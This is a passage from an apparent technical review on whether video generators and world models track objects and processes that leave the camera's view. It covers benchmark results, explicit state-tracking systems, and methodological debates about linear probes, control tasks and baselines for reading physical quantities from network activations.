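where L_yes and L_no are the log-scores that the model gives to the two answers. Some questions look for the right ending and count as p, while others look for a wrong one and count as 1 − p. If the judge gives 0.8 to "the cat is on the bed" and 0.4 to "the cat is still on the floor", the video scores (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. A model's average of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that 62 per cent of its endings were right. As a check, human annotators compared pairs of videos, and the automatic score for the target's state pointed the opposite way in 8 of 136 pairs.

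Lu and colleagues conclude that when a target returns to view, current systems resume it in the state it had when it left. Better pictures don't seem to help much. Across the 23 models, the scores for position and for state while the target is in view correlate at 0.97, but either correlates with the scores after the return at only 0.60 to 0.79. Camera movement determines whether the target leaves and comes back. Turning the camera one way gave 40 per cent usable returns, against 13 per cent the other way, but the state score after the return changed by less than 0.01.

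The kind of event matters more. Events that move the object raise the state score after the return by 0.038, and events that change it in place lower it by 0.068. Gen3C, which keeps a 3D record of the scene, brings the target back in 73 per cent of its clips, more often than any other model. It scores 0.711 when the object moved and 0.559 when it changed in place. Lu and colleagues explain that a stored record of surfaces can't contain a change that happened while the camera was elsewhere, and they describe this as memory for where things were but not for what happened to them.

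The scores support the frozen-scene account less well than the headline suggests. A model that froze the scene would also fail on moved objects, so either some of the movement happens before the camera leaves or the model continues some of it while the camera is away. The state score also drops for any wrong ending, whether the cat is still on the floor or has disappeared. And in 14 of the 23 models, the state score is higher after the return than while the target is in view. The two scores cover different sets of clips, so they aren't strictly comparable, but many of these models evidently draw events badly even when they are on screen. Some of the error after the return therefore probably isn't caused by the time off screen.

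The camera-controlled version of Wan 2.1 has a state score after the return of 0.66 with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.62 with 14 billion. The larger model also brings the target back in more clips, 18.2 per cent against 13.8. Counts that Lu and colleagues give for another model imply that each model made 500 clips. If so, the scores cover about 91 returns for the larger model and 69 for the smaller, in different sets of scenes, and a drop of 0.04 could easily be noise. The result is better evidence that a tenfold increase in size brought no large improvement than that it lowered the score. The two sizes of Wan 2.2 that Lu and colleagues tested also scored close together, at 0.664 for the smaller and 0.649 for the larger.

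Models with added memory don't close the gap either. HyDRA, which has a dedicated memory for objects that leave and re-enter the view, follows the requested camera path most precisely but has the lowest state score after the return, 0.445. LiveWorld, which simulates selected objects while they are off screen, reaches 0.600.

### Processes that stop when the view is blocked

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tests whether processes freeze while they are out of view, since a frozen process is easier to recognise than a wrong ending. Its benchmark, STEVO-Bench, has 225 tasks in which something should keep changing on its own, such as a match burning down, a glass filling or an air mattress deflating. Each task gives the model a first image and a prompt that starts the process. For ordinary generators, the prompt also asks for the view to be blocked, for example by a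 sheet of cardboard or by the lights going out, and then to clear. Models with camera controls get a path that turns away from the object and back.

Each video goes through five automatic checks, all run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two test whether the view was blocked and whether the process started. The other three test whether the process advanced in the meantime, whether the result is physically plausible, and whether the scene is the same as before. A video succeeds only if it passes all five. The table gives the percentages for the last three checks and for overall success.

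| Model | Process advanced | Physically plausible | Same scene | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4 | 82.6 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1 | 85.5 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 7.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.1 | 42.1 | 59.1 | 0.9 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 1.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 0.5 |
| Genie 3 (camera) | 2.9 | 15.2 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| HY-WorldPlay (camera) | 0.0 | 72.2 | 88.2 | 0.0 |
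| LingBot-World (camera) | 3.4 | 40.7 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| GEN3C (camera) | 0.0 | 30.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 |

HY-WorldPlay shows the pattern most clearly. The scene nearly always comes back looking the same, and the process never advances. A frozen scene can pass the physics check because Ma and colleagues tell the judge to flag only active violations, so a glass that has stopped filling does not count as an error.

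Blocking the view does much of the damage. When Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro generate the same kinds of process in full view, the process advances in 84.6 per cent of videos and 46.2 per cent succeed. With the view blocked, Ma and colleagues report 17.4 and 12.4 per cent. (These don't match the averages of the two models in the table, which are 15.3 and 8.4, but the drop is large either way.)

The figures for the weaker generators are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues describe success as a share of the videos in which the blocking and the starting action both worked. CogVideoX 1.5 blocked the view properly in only 22.2 per cent of cases, or about 50 videos if it made one per task. One success in 50 would be 2 per cent, so its 0.5 per cent success rate looks like a share of all the tasks. If so, it partly reflects videos that never hid the object. Veo 3 blocked the view in 81.6 per cent of cases,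 so its result is more reliable. The judgements are also noisy. The automatic check agreed with a human annotator 79.5 per cent of the time on whether a process advanced, and two humans agreed with each other 74.7 per cent of the time.

Ma and colleagues also found that in models with camera controls, when the process does continue, the camera tends to stop following commands. In one clip, the commands repeatedly direct the camera to turn right, but it tilts up to follow a rocket. They suspect the training data is the cause. Developers often teach camera control with rendered tours of static scenes, so the data rarely combines a moving camera with a changing world.

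The idea that generators repeat their training data rests on earlier work. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video diffusion models on simulated moving balls. The models predicted motion almost perfectly within the range of the training data, but outside it they imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Lu and colleagues later reported a similar result for unseen events. When HyDRA, a model trained on synthetic clips of objects leaving and re-entering the frame, has to draw something it has not observed, it generates scenes like those clips. Later probing results are less discouraging, because Esmati and colleagues could read launch velocities from the activations of three generators, as the previous section described. Imitation in the output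 therefore doesn't mean that the activations lack the velocity.

### What output tests cannot separate

Ma and colleagues grant that success in full view suggests that a model has internal knowledge of how a process should unfold. This is knowledge of how matches burn in general, and it doesn't establish whether the model also tracks how far this particular match has burned while the cardboard covers it. The finished video is only partial evidence of that, because a model could hold the state and still draw the result incorrectly, or draw it correctly without holding the state.

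| | The frames show the right result | The frames show a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| The model holds the state | The activations place the cat on the bed, and so do the frames | The activations place the cat on the bed, but the frames show it on the floor |
| The model does not hold the state | The frames show the cat on the bed because similar training clips end that way | The activations have lost the jump, and the frames repeat the last view of the cat |

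A test on output alone shows whether the ending is correct, but not whether the model tracked what happened out of view. If a cat jumps and the returning view still shows it on the floor, the model may have lost track of the jump, or it may have tracked the jump and the later blocks copied the old frames anyway. A diffusion transformer could plausibly copy this way because the tokens for the returning view can draw directly on the tokens for the first view, which look almost right. A correct ending is also ambiguous, because a model can redraw a still room from its earlier frames without any record of hidden objects.

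Sometimes a model's design determines which diagnosis is right. AETHER, another camera-controlled model that Ma and colleagues tried, can use only 41 frames of context, so it loses an object once none of those frames shows a trace of it. Missing state is the right diagnosis for a model like this. Wan and CogVideoX attend to the whole clip, so either diagnosis remains possible for them.

Skeptics can argue that a hidden state makes no practical difference if it never reaches the frames. That is mostly true for people who only want good videos, but less true for those who want to monitor or repair a model, since a model that holds the right answer but draws the wrong one needs a different repair from a model that never had the answer. Skeptics can also argue that the burden of proof isn't on them. Two benchmarks with different designs found that videos rarely show the correct outcome of hidden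 events, and the simplest explanation is that the models don't compute those events. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but only a test inside the network, such as the one Xie and Alanwar built for hidden balls, can confirm it.

### Saved state and trained permanence

Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, makes a different argument against this diagnosis. The software that runs a world model usually handles each request separately and frees the memory when the request ends. This works for language models because the software can recompute what it needs from the text. But a world model's next frames also depend on things the software can't recompute, such as the state of the random number generator. Lin argues that some of the benchmark failures attributed to the model happen because the software discarded this information.

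Lin starts a scene, saves the data the next step will read, runs the model through an excursion, then loads the saved data and continues. In all three models, the continuation is byte-for-byte identical to a run without the excursion. Replacing only the random number generator's state breaks the match, which shows that the model depends on the saved data.

| Model | What Lin saves besides the random state | Size |
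|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Nano | The latest image | 1.38 MB |
| WorldMem | A bank of compressed past frames, with camera positions | 185 KB |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | Stored attention data for a window of recent frames | About 1.67 GB |

The identical continuation is not very surprising, since a program given the same inputs and random numbers should give the same output. It does show that software for world models should save this data, which Lin finds takes a tiny fraction of the time spent generating. It doesn't answer WRBench, because restoring the data returns the world to the moment of departure, so the cat would still be on the floor. Lin acknowledges this and claims only to return a world unchanged, without simulating what happened in the meantime. In WRBench the camera also leaves and returns within a single video, so a model that generates the whole clip in one run has no break at which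 the software could lose anything.

Lin's measurements even give the sceptics some support. As Lin runs it, Cosmos3-Nano carries only one image and eight bytes of random state from one step to the next. A ball hidden behind a box is in neither, so there is no unseen state to probe between steps. WorldMem's memory bank does hold earlier views, but these are records of what the camera saw, much like the *where* memory that Lu and colleagues find insufficient.

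A second reply is to accept that models do badly now and try to train the ability into them. For *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 small programs that render physical events in the 3D software Blender. Ninety of them concern objects that go out of sight, and sixty concern solid objects that block, support or strike one another. In one program, a ball sits under the front one of three cups on a turntable, the turntable makes half a turn, and the model has to lift the cup now at the back. The model gets the first 60 frames of each 120-frame clip and must generate the rest, where the decisive event happens.

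Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos3-Nano, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 1.5 million of these clips and compared the result, PWM-WROP, with 13 other systems on 300 new clips. Twenty human raters saw pairs of unlabelled continuations and chose the better one. PWM-WROP came third overall and first among the four systems that extend a clip from its last frame. Its rating was about 220 points above the second-best of those four, which corresponds to winning roughly 78 per cent of direct comparisons. It ranked first on still objects that a moving screen covers, third on both objects that pass behind something and objects in containers, and only eighth on collisions.

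It is hard to say how much of this is due to the training. The test clips come from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the model had already been trained on every type of puzzle. The 14 systems do not include the original Cosmos3-Nano, so there is no measurement from before the training, and Zhang and colleagues say that differences in architecture could explain part of the gap. The raters also judged natural motion and agreement with the prompt, not only permanence. Still, the model can find the right cup after half a turn, which most current generators do badly, and training on purpose-made clips is the most likely reason.

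If the improvement is real, it is evidence that this kind of model can be trained to track hidden objects, but it doesn't show what the training changed. Fine-tuning may have given the network a state it lacked, or it may have taught the later blocks to use a state already there. In both cases, a video moves from the right column of the two-by-two table to the left.

### Writing the state down

If a generator keeps no reliable state of its own, an obvious remedy is to add a separate component that stores facts about the world in a form people can read, updates them after each action, and uses them to guide what the video model draws. People can then look up whether a hidden door is open instead of using a probe to find out.

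Venturoli, Savov and colleagues (2026), in *StateCraft*, built such a system for a simulated file manager, where a click often changes something that is not on screen. Deleting a file, for example, changes the contents of the Trash, which the user may not open until much later. The state is a graph in which each node stands for one folder or dialog box and lists its contents. Write M_t for the whole graph, o_t for the node on screen and a_t for the user's action. Each step then has three parts:

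1. A small language model takes o_t, a_t and any relevant nodes from memory, and outputs the next node o_{t+1} and a list of changes Δ_t. It gets no images.
2. The system applies the changes to the graph, M_{t+1} = M_t ⊕ Δ_t, including changes to folders that are out of view.
3. A video model, in the best version a modified Wan 2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters, draws the next frame from the earlier frames, the action and the text of o_{t+1}.

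To test memory, Venturoli and colleagues had each system open a folder, visit others and return after between 32 and 512 actions. They compared the two pictures of the folder with SSIM, a similarity score on which unrelated folders get about 0.5. StateCraft stayed near 0.9 at every distance, whereas most alternatives scored between 0.5 and 0.6. StateCraft also uses information from inside the video model. Small classifiers trained on the model's activations detect whether the displayed folder has changed, which let the system skip 40.8 per cent of its calls to the language model with a small loss of picture quality.

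The language model predicted the next node correctly for 86 per cent of held-out actions. Errors can also arise when the video model draws a frame that doesn't match the state. Venturoli and colleagues measured this by editing the state directly, for instance by changing a file's name or type, while leaving the earlier frames as they were. They then checked whether the changed region of the next frame was closer to the edited version than to the old one, and it was for 81 per cent of the edits. The figure was 98 per cent when a file's type changed out of view and the user then returned to the folder, but only 48 per cent when the edit put a new file in an empty space. When the earlier frames were real recordings showing the old name, the new name appeared in only 64 per cent of cases. The video model still has those frames in its input, and they sometimes outweigh the edited state.

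So roughly one edit in five left a picture that disagreed with the written state. The graph shows what the language model recorded, which may differ from what the user, or a robot trained on the footage, will see. Explicit state makes hidden facts readable, but it also introduces a new kind of error, in which the frames contradict the state.

StateCraft also works only in settings where the designers can list in advance what the state should contain. Venturoli and colleagues tried one setting outside software, simulated apartments in which a switch controls the light in another room. They told the video model whether the light was on, and a classifier could then distinguish lit rooms from dark ones in its output with an AUC of 0.864 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.542 without that information. The simulator supplied the state, so the experiment tested only how well the model draws a state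 it is given.

The gap between state and frames is wider in busier 3D scenes. *WorldRuler* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a graph of objects and rules for a game-like world. Under one such rule, a switch might open a gate elsewhere, so the gate should already be open when the player first reaches it. In tests in simulated homes, objects that a rule had changed off screen appeared correctly at first sight in only 29.69 per cent of cases. The test is strict because it requires both the right object and the right condition, and it counts an uncertain verdict from the automatic judge as a failure. Even so, the state recorded in the graph was correct far more often than the frames.

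*WorldRuler* makes this mismatch unusually informative because the system also reads and corrects the video latent while it denoises. At each step, the video model's output gives an estimate of the finished latent. Zhai and colleagues average the part of it that covers the object into a vector a and apply a linear reader, ŝ = A·a + b, which they fitted beforehand on real videos. The reader is a linear probe on the latent. If its value differs from the target s\*, they add a correction,

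a′ = a + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(s\* − ŝ)

which makes the readout equal the target exactly. Take a reader with A = (1, 2) and b = 0. For a = (1, 1) it returns 3. If the target is 8, then AAᵀ = 5 and the correction is (1, 2) × 5/5 = (1, 2), so a′ = (2, 3) and the reader returns 2 + 6 = 8. A trained network then makes further adjustments that leave the readout unchanged, so that the object also looks natural.

Without this replacement step, off-screen changes appeared correctly at first sight in 12.90 per cent of cases, so setting the readout does help, but it doesn't guarantee that the video shows the change. Across all rule events in the simulated homes, the judge found the required change on the right object 58.47 per cent of the time. Zhai and colleagues note that their equation determines only the reader's value, not how the finished video looks. Some of the failures may come from correcting the wrong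 region, or from later denoising steps that undo the change.

Zhai and colleagues respond by keeping two records, one of what the rules require and one of what a separate perception model finds in the generated frames. The perception model doesn't receive the required answer. If the rules require an open gate and the frames show a closed one, the system keeps the requirement and tries to correct the gate in the next stretch of video. It can't change footage it has already delivered.

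## The view that a readable quantity need not be the model's own knowledge

Methodological sceptics deny that a good probe score proves that a model keeps track of a quantity. In their view, a probe that predicts a ball's speed may be computing it from other information in the activations, and the network itself may never represent or use the speed. If they are right, training more probes will not be enough to settle the dispute between the first two views.

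Most of this criticism comes from research on language models, where probes have a longer history. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews that work and traces the problem to training the network and the probe separately. The probe's training doesn't involve the network's own task, so the probe's score can't show whether the network uses the property. In one experiment in the review, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so knowing the property couldn't help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict it from the activations. Other studies in the review found that probes can extract a lot of information even from networks with random weights.

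### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a score the probe could have produced by memorising. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and give it to that word wherever it occurs. The tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The measure is

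selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the neural network could have reached almost the same score by memorising, so its result is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

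Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut to the part of speech.

In video, the counterpart of a recurring word is a recurring object or scene. If the same red ball appears in fifty clips and always rolls fast, a probe could get the speed right from the colour. The label shuffles that Kneifl and colleagues ran would not expose this, because shuffling breaks the link between speed and every cue, including colour, so the score drops to zero whichever cue the probe used. A control task would give each colour a random speed and keep it the same in training and test clips, so a high score would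 show that the probe can memorise speeds by colour.

Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task simply memorises the answers, which makes the task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control tasks ranked its own probe as the least selective, while its other tests ranked the same probe as the most selective. It also questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information a random task needs. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, and the same problem arises for properties of whole clips, such as gravity.

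Researchers still use control tasks, and some have adapted them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a language model at successive positions in its reasoning, where the position alone partly predicts the label. One of its controls shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it. Video researchers could similarly shuffle labels only among clips of the same scene.

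### What the activations add to a baseline

Even a selective probe needs something to be compared with. The usual method subtracts a baseline's score from the score on the activations. Write φ for the activations, B for the baseline and Perf for a probe's score on held-out data:

Perf(φ) − Perf(B)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show that this difference misleads when the two hold different parts of the answer. They propose training one probe on both together and another on the baseline alone:

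Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets mean that the probe gets the two vectors side by side, and the zeros stand in for the missing activations.

Suppose a probe must classify a ball as heavy or light in 100 held-out clips. The ball's appearance in the first frame gives the answer in 80 clips, and only its motion does in the other 20. A probe on the first frame gets the 80 right and half of the other 20 by guessing, so it scores 90. A probe on a layer that holds only the motion cue for those 20 gets them right and half of the 80 by guessing, so it scores 60. Subtracting the first-frame score from the layer's score gives 60 − 90 = −30, which wrongly suggests that the layer adds nothing. A probe on both gets all 100 right, so the conditional gain is 100 − 90 = 10, which is what the layer adds to the first frame.

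Hewitt and colleagues express the gain as usable information. By the ordinary (Shannon) measure, processing can never add information. But an encrypted document holds as much about its topic as the plain text, and only the plain text helps a reader without the key. Usable information counts only what a stated family V of probes can extract, for example all linear ones. The uncertainty H_V(Y | R) that remains about a label Y, given a representation R, is the lowest average of −log f(y | r) that any probe f in the family can reach, and the conditional gain is

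H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ)

The choice of method affected a finding about RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above its word vectors. Subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the word vectors decays, while what the network adds from context persists much deeper.

### The model's own estimate

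For a diffusion model, the choice of baseline matters even more. Kneifl and colleagues compare their probes with the noisy latent that enters the network. A stricter baseline is the model's own estimate, which is the finished sample that its output implies at a given denoising step. In the flow-matching notation from the first section, the estimate is

Ẑ_1 = Z_t + (1 − t) · v(Z_t, t)

The estimate is where the latent would end up if the velocity stayed the same for the rest of the run. In the earlier sampler example, an entry at −1.0 with a velocity of 1.6 has an estimate of 0.6. After one step of 0.25, the entry is at −0.6 with a velocity of 1.2, and the estimate becomes −0.6 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.3. At the end of the run, the estimate is the finished sample.

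Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, looked for hidden physical knowledge and found very little. The models turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into the joint positions of a moving body. They produce no video, but physical labels can be computed exactly from the joint positions instead of being judged from pixels. Ghorbani recorded every layer, the noisy input and the model's own estimate at six denoising steps, for the 50-step and 1,000-step versions of a model called MDM and for a second model, MotionDiffuse. The main data are 9,000 motions from 250 prompts, and a further set of prompts adds more jumps.

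The noisy input is a weak baseline because it is mostly noise early in the run. A fifth of the way through, a linear probe on it predicted the finished motion's dynamic balance, which is how far the centre of mass, adjusted for its velocity, lies inside or outside the area under the feet, with an R² of only 0.38. A working denoiser must improve on that internally, and its current estimate of the finished motion shows how much it has already improved. Information counts as hidden only if it is in the activations and a good reader could not recover it from that estimate.

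It can't be the other way round. MDM computes the estimate from its activations and the noisy input, so

I(y; x̂_0) ≤ I(y; a, x_t)

where I is Shannon information, y the label, x̂_0 the estimate, a the activations of a layer and x_t the noisy input. The activations and input together always hold at least as much about the outcome as the estimate does. If a probe on a layer beats a weaker reader of the estimate, it may just have had an easier job. The test therefore has to be conditional, with the estimate as the baseline and equally flexible probes on both sides.

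The usual comparison did suggest hidden knowledge. For dynamic balance in the 50-step MDM, the best layer reached an R² of 0.838, against 0.783 for the balance computed directly from the estimate and 0.723 for a linear probe on the estimate. Ghorbani then tuned every probe on held-out prompts, allowed small neural networks as well as linear probes, and gave the probes on the estimate the physical quantities computed from it. The table shows results for the same model a fifth of the way through denoising. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive frame above a random negative one.

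| Property of the finished motion | Layer | Estimate | Both | Gain from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic balance (R²) | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| Body in flight (AUC) | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.972 | −0.004 |
| Floating or falling, jump prompts (AUC) | 0.969 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.000 |
| Fall rate, jump prompts (R²) | 0.427 | 0.351 | 0.428 | +0.077 |

A gain of zero might mean that the test is not sensitive enough, so Ghorbani planted a weak artificial signal in the layer, sized to add 0.005 to R² for dynamic balance, and the procedure detected it. For flight and floating, the overall AUC hardly changed even with larger planted signals, so the evidence for no gain comes from a finer score that compares only samples of the same prompt at the same frame.

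The fall rate of jumps is the exception. For probes that minimise squared error, the gain converts into usable information as

½ ln[(1 − R²_estimate) / (1 − R²_both)] = ½ ln(0.649 / 0.572) ≈ 0.063 nats

The 95 per cent interval for the gain in R² runs from 0.051 to 0.107, and the prompt's text doesn't explain the gain. The gain is nearly the same in the 1,000-step MDM. It shrinks to 0.043 two fifths of the way through and falls below 0.02 by three fifths. On MotionDiffuse it is only 0.025, and it disappeared in one of two repeat fits. So the layers hold something that the estimate doesn't yet show, but the difference soon becomes small.

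The amount of training data can also reverse such a comparison. In a pilot with 64 prompts, about the size of many video benchmarks, the balance computed from the estimate beat the best layer. The balance is a single number and needs almost no training, while the probe on the layer has 512 inputs and overtook the balance only somewhere between 52 and 100 training prompts.

The result is the sceptics' best evidence, but the models are far smaller than video generators, and Ghorbani names the same test inside a video diffusion model as the natural next step. A stronger probe might also find more in the layers. Another limit is that the labels describe the motion the model produces. If a generated body floats, the probe's correct answer is "floating", so the test would miss a layer that represented where the body ought to be. The result therefore counts against the claim that activations predict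 the output better than the model's own draft does, but it doesn't show whether they ever represent the correct motion when the output is wrong.

### The input baseline in the video studies

Esmati and colleagues base their claim that the transformer constructs the plausibility signal on the chance score they got from the autoencoder latents. Ghorbani re-examined this result too, encoding the 360 development videos of IntPhys with Wan 2.1's autoencoder, and got the same chance score from latents averaged over space and time. Linear probes that kept the time axis and a coarse four-by-four grid of the image picked the possible video from a pair less than 55 per cent of the time.

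A fixed transformation of the probe's input made a large difference. Ghorbani took the absolute change in each grid cell from one latent frame to the next, and a linear probe on these numbers picked the right video in 77.9 per cent of pairs. Adding the grid values themselves raised this to 79.6 per cent. With shuffled labels, 95 per cent of runs scored below 56.7 per cent.

A toy case shows why taking the absolute value helps. The value in a cell goes 1, 1, 0, 0 in one video, as a ball leaves, and 1, 0, 1, 0 in another, as the ball flickers in and out. Both average 0.5, and in both the signed changes add up to −1. The absolute changes add up to 1 in the first video and 3 in the second. A linear probe can't take absolute values, so it misses this difference.

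So the information is in the latent, and the transformer may only make it easier to read. Ghorbani's probe got 62.1 per cent of single videos right, while Esmati and colleagues reported 81.27 per cent for WAN's activations. Their figure is an average over IntPhys and InfLevel, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Ghorbani also had to reconstruct Esmati and colleagues' latent baseline from its description, because their public code omits it.

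### Readouts that change what they measure

Stronger readers may not always be better, despite what Ghorbani's results might suggest. Some tests go beyond a probe and fine-tune the network, which means retraining it on the quantity of interest, and then score the retrained network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this can destroy what the test is meant to study. They compare fine-tuning with a linear probe on the frozen network, using networks that learn to predict the next state of a physical simulation.

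One test uses simulated supernova explosions, which all the networks predicted badly under unfamiliar conditions. A linear probe for the total internal energy was off by 140 per cent on average. After full fine-tuning on the same target, the error fell to 18 per cent and the correlation with the true energy rose to 0.71. Someone who saw only the second result would think the network already knew physics that it probably learned during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a network with no earlier training would check this more directly.

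In a second test, on planetary orbits, fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Internò and colleagues took a transformer with 109 million parameters that had learned to continue orbits, and tried to recover the gravitational force on the planet in 50 test sets outside the training range. The linear probe on the frozen network reached a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for the same probe on the raw input. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 0.65, and fine-tuning the whole network gave 0.05. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and fine-tuning weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but left its encoding of mass intact. Vafa and colleagues had earlier used this kind of test to argue that such transformers don't learn the underlying forces, but on the new account, the fine-tuning itself erased the evidence of what the network had learned.

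The findings support a narrower conclusion than the paper's general warning against strong readouts. On the orbits, a small neural network trained on the frozen activations did about as well as the linear probe (0.88), so the damage came from changing the network, not from the probe's flexibility. The team also chose the best layer using the test sets, which slightly inflates the 0.91.

A third test, on a turbulent gas, is weak for a different reason. The energy there is 1.5 times the summed pressure, and pressure is one of the network's inputs, so the law that the probe recovers (energy ≈ 1.48 × pressure) only rescales an input. Even so, a probe on the raw input reached a correlation of only 0.32, against 0.83 for the probe on the layer. The raw-input probe had a separate weight for every grid point, while the layer probe shared its weights across all points, so the layer probe was probably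 much easier to fit. The comparison therefore lacks the equally good readers that Ghorbani asks for.

Allowing only linear probes would also be a mistake, because that restriction made plausibility look absent from Wan's latent. The choice between a linear and a flexible probe matters less than using the same kind on both sides of the comparison and leaving the network unchanged.

### Correlated targets

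A probe can pass all these comparisons and still read a different quantity from the one it was trained to predict. Ghorbani's own first gravity score is an example. The label was the downward acceleration fitted to each stretch when the body is off the ground, and a linear probe on the best layer of the 50-step MDM reached an R² of 0.82. But about three quarters of the labelled frames came from bodies that hover and barely fall, a common fault of these models, so the probe mostly had to tell hovering from falling.

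For example, suppose four stretches have fitted accelerations of 0, 0, 9 and 11 metres per second squared, with a mean of 5. The squared deviations from the mean total 25 + 25 + 16 + 36 = 102. A probe that separates only hovering bodies from falling ones predicts 0, 0, 10 and 10, and its squared errors total 2. Its R² is 1 − 2/102, or 0.98, although it doesn't distinguish fast falls from slow ones. When Ghorbani scored only the falling stretches in the main data, the linear probe's R² dropped to 0.27, though on few examples.

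The same thing can easily happen in video. If all the balls in a set of clips weigh about the same, a probe for momentum can succeed by reading speed. If stronger gravity always makes a ball land earlier, a probe for gravity may be reading when the ball lands. Researchers can break these links by varying the quantities independently, or by comparing only clips in which the confounding quantity is the same.

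### Checks for a probing claim

Ghorbani found no earlier study that compared its probes with an equally well-tuned reader of the model's own estimate, and that includes the video studies by Esmati, Kneifl and Tang and their colleagues. A claim that a video model holds a quantity should pass six checks:

1. Input baseline: the same kind of probe, tuned with the same care, scores clearly lower on what enters the network, even after simple fixed operations such as absolute frame-to-frame change.
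2. Own-estimate baseline: adding the activations to a reader of the estimate at the same denoising step raises the score. A planted signal shows how small a gain the test can detect.
3. Shuffled labels: the score beats repeated shuffles, including shuffles only among clips of the same scene.
4. Matched scenes: the probe separates clips that differ in the target quantity and in as little else as possible.
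5. Transfer: the probe works, without retraining, on scenes and values outside its training data.
6. Intervention: changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the frames as predicted. Of the six, only this check tests whether the model uses the quantity.

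## Whether the network adds to its input: depth, camera position and motion

The three views first differ on whether a network infers anything about a scene or only passes on what its input already shows. Processing can't add information about a clip, but it can make a quantity, such as the distance to a wall, easier for a simple probe to read. Researchers who think that models hold more than their frames show count this as building physical structure. Methodological sceptics reply that a probe on the activations may beat the baseline only because the baseline was bad at extracting the quantity from the same input. How strong the evidence is therefore depends on what the researchers compared the activations with.

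### Depth in an image generator

The early evidence comes from still images. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained without depth data. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each and removed those with offensive content, visible corruption or no sense of depth, which left 617. Two outside models then labelled the finished images. MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel, and TRACER outlined the most prominent object. They trained a separate linear probe for each of 16 attention layers at each denoising step, using 246 of the images, and tested the probes on the other 371.

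The depth score is the root-mean-square error, where lower is better. The outline score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas divided by their sum. If the prediction covers 100 pixels, the label covers 120 and they share 90, the score is 180/220, or 0.82. The two baselines are the autoencoder's own attention layer, run on the partly denoised latent, and a copy of the denoising network with random weights.

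| Source of the activations | Outline, step 5 | Outline, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Network with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The probe scores poorly on a network with random weights, so it could not have produced the results by itself. By the last step, the autoencoder gives a fair outline of the object, so the denoising network adds little to the outline. For depth, the denoising network still does much better than the autoencoder.

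The network also settles the layout early. At step 5, decoding the latent still gives an image that is mostly noise. In one example, a hotel room, the probe showed the layout by then, whereas MiDaS failed on the decoded images until step 11. That comparison flatters the probe, because developers build depth estimators like MiDaS for natural images and not for noise. A fairer rival would be a reader trained on the noisy images, or on the model's own estimate of the finished one. (Chen and colleagues also moved objects by editing the activations, which is evidence about whether the network uses the layout.)

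### Where the camera is

Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024), in *AC3D*, looked for the camera's position in a text-to-video diffusion transformer with 11.5 billion parameters and 32 blocks. They used 1,000 clips of 49 frames from RealEstate10K, a dataset of mostly static scenes with known camera paths. The model had not been trained on this dataset. For every block at each of eight noise levels, they fitted a ridge regression on 900 clips to predict three rotation angles and three position coordinates in every frame, and tested it on the other 100. The smallest errors were about 0.025 for rotation and 0.48 for position. Predictions improved from around block 9 and were best between blocks 13 and 21.

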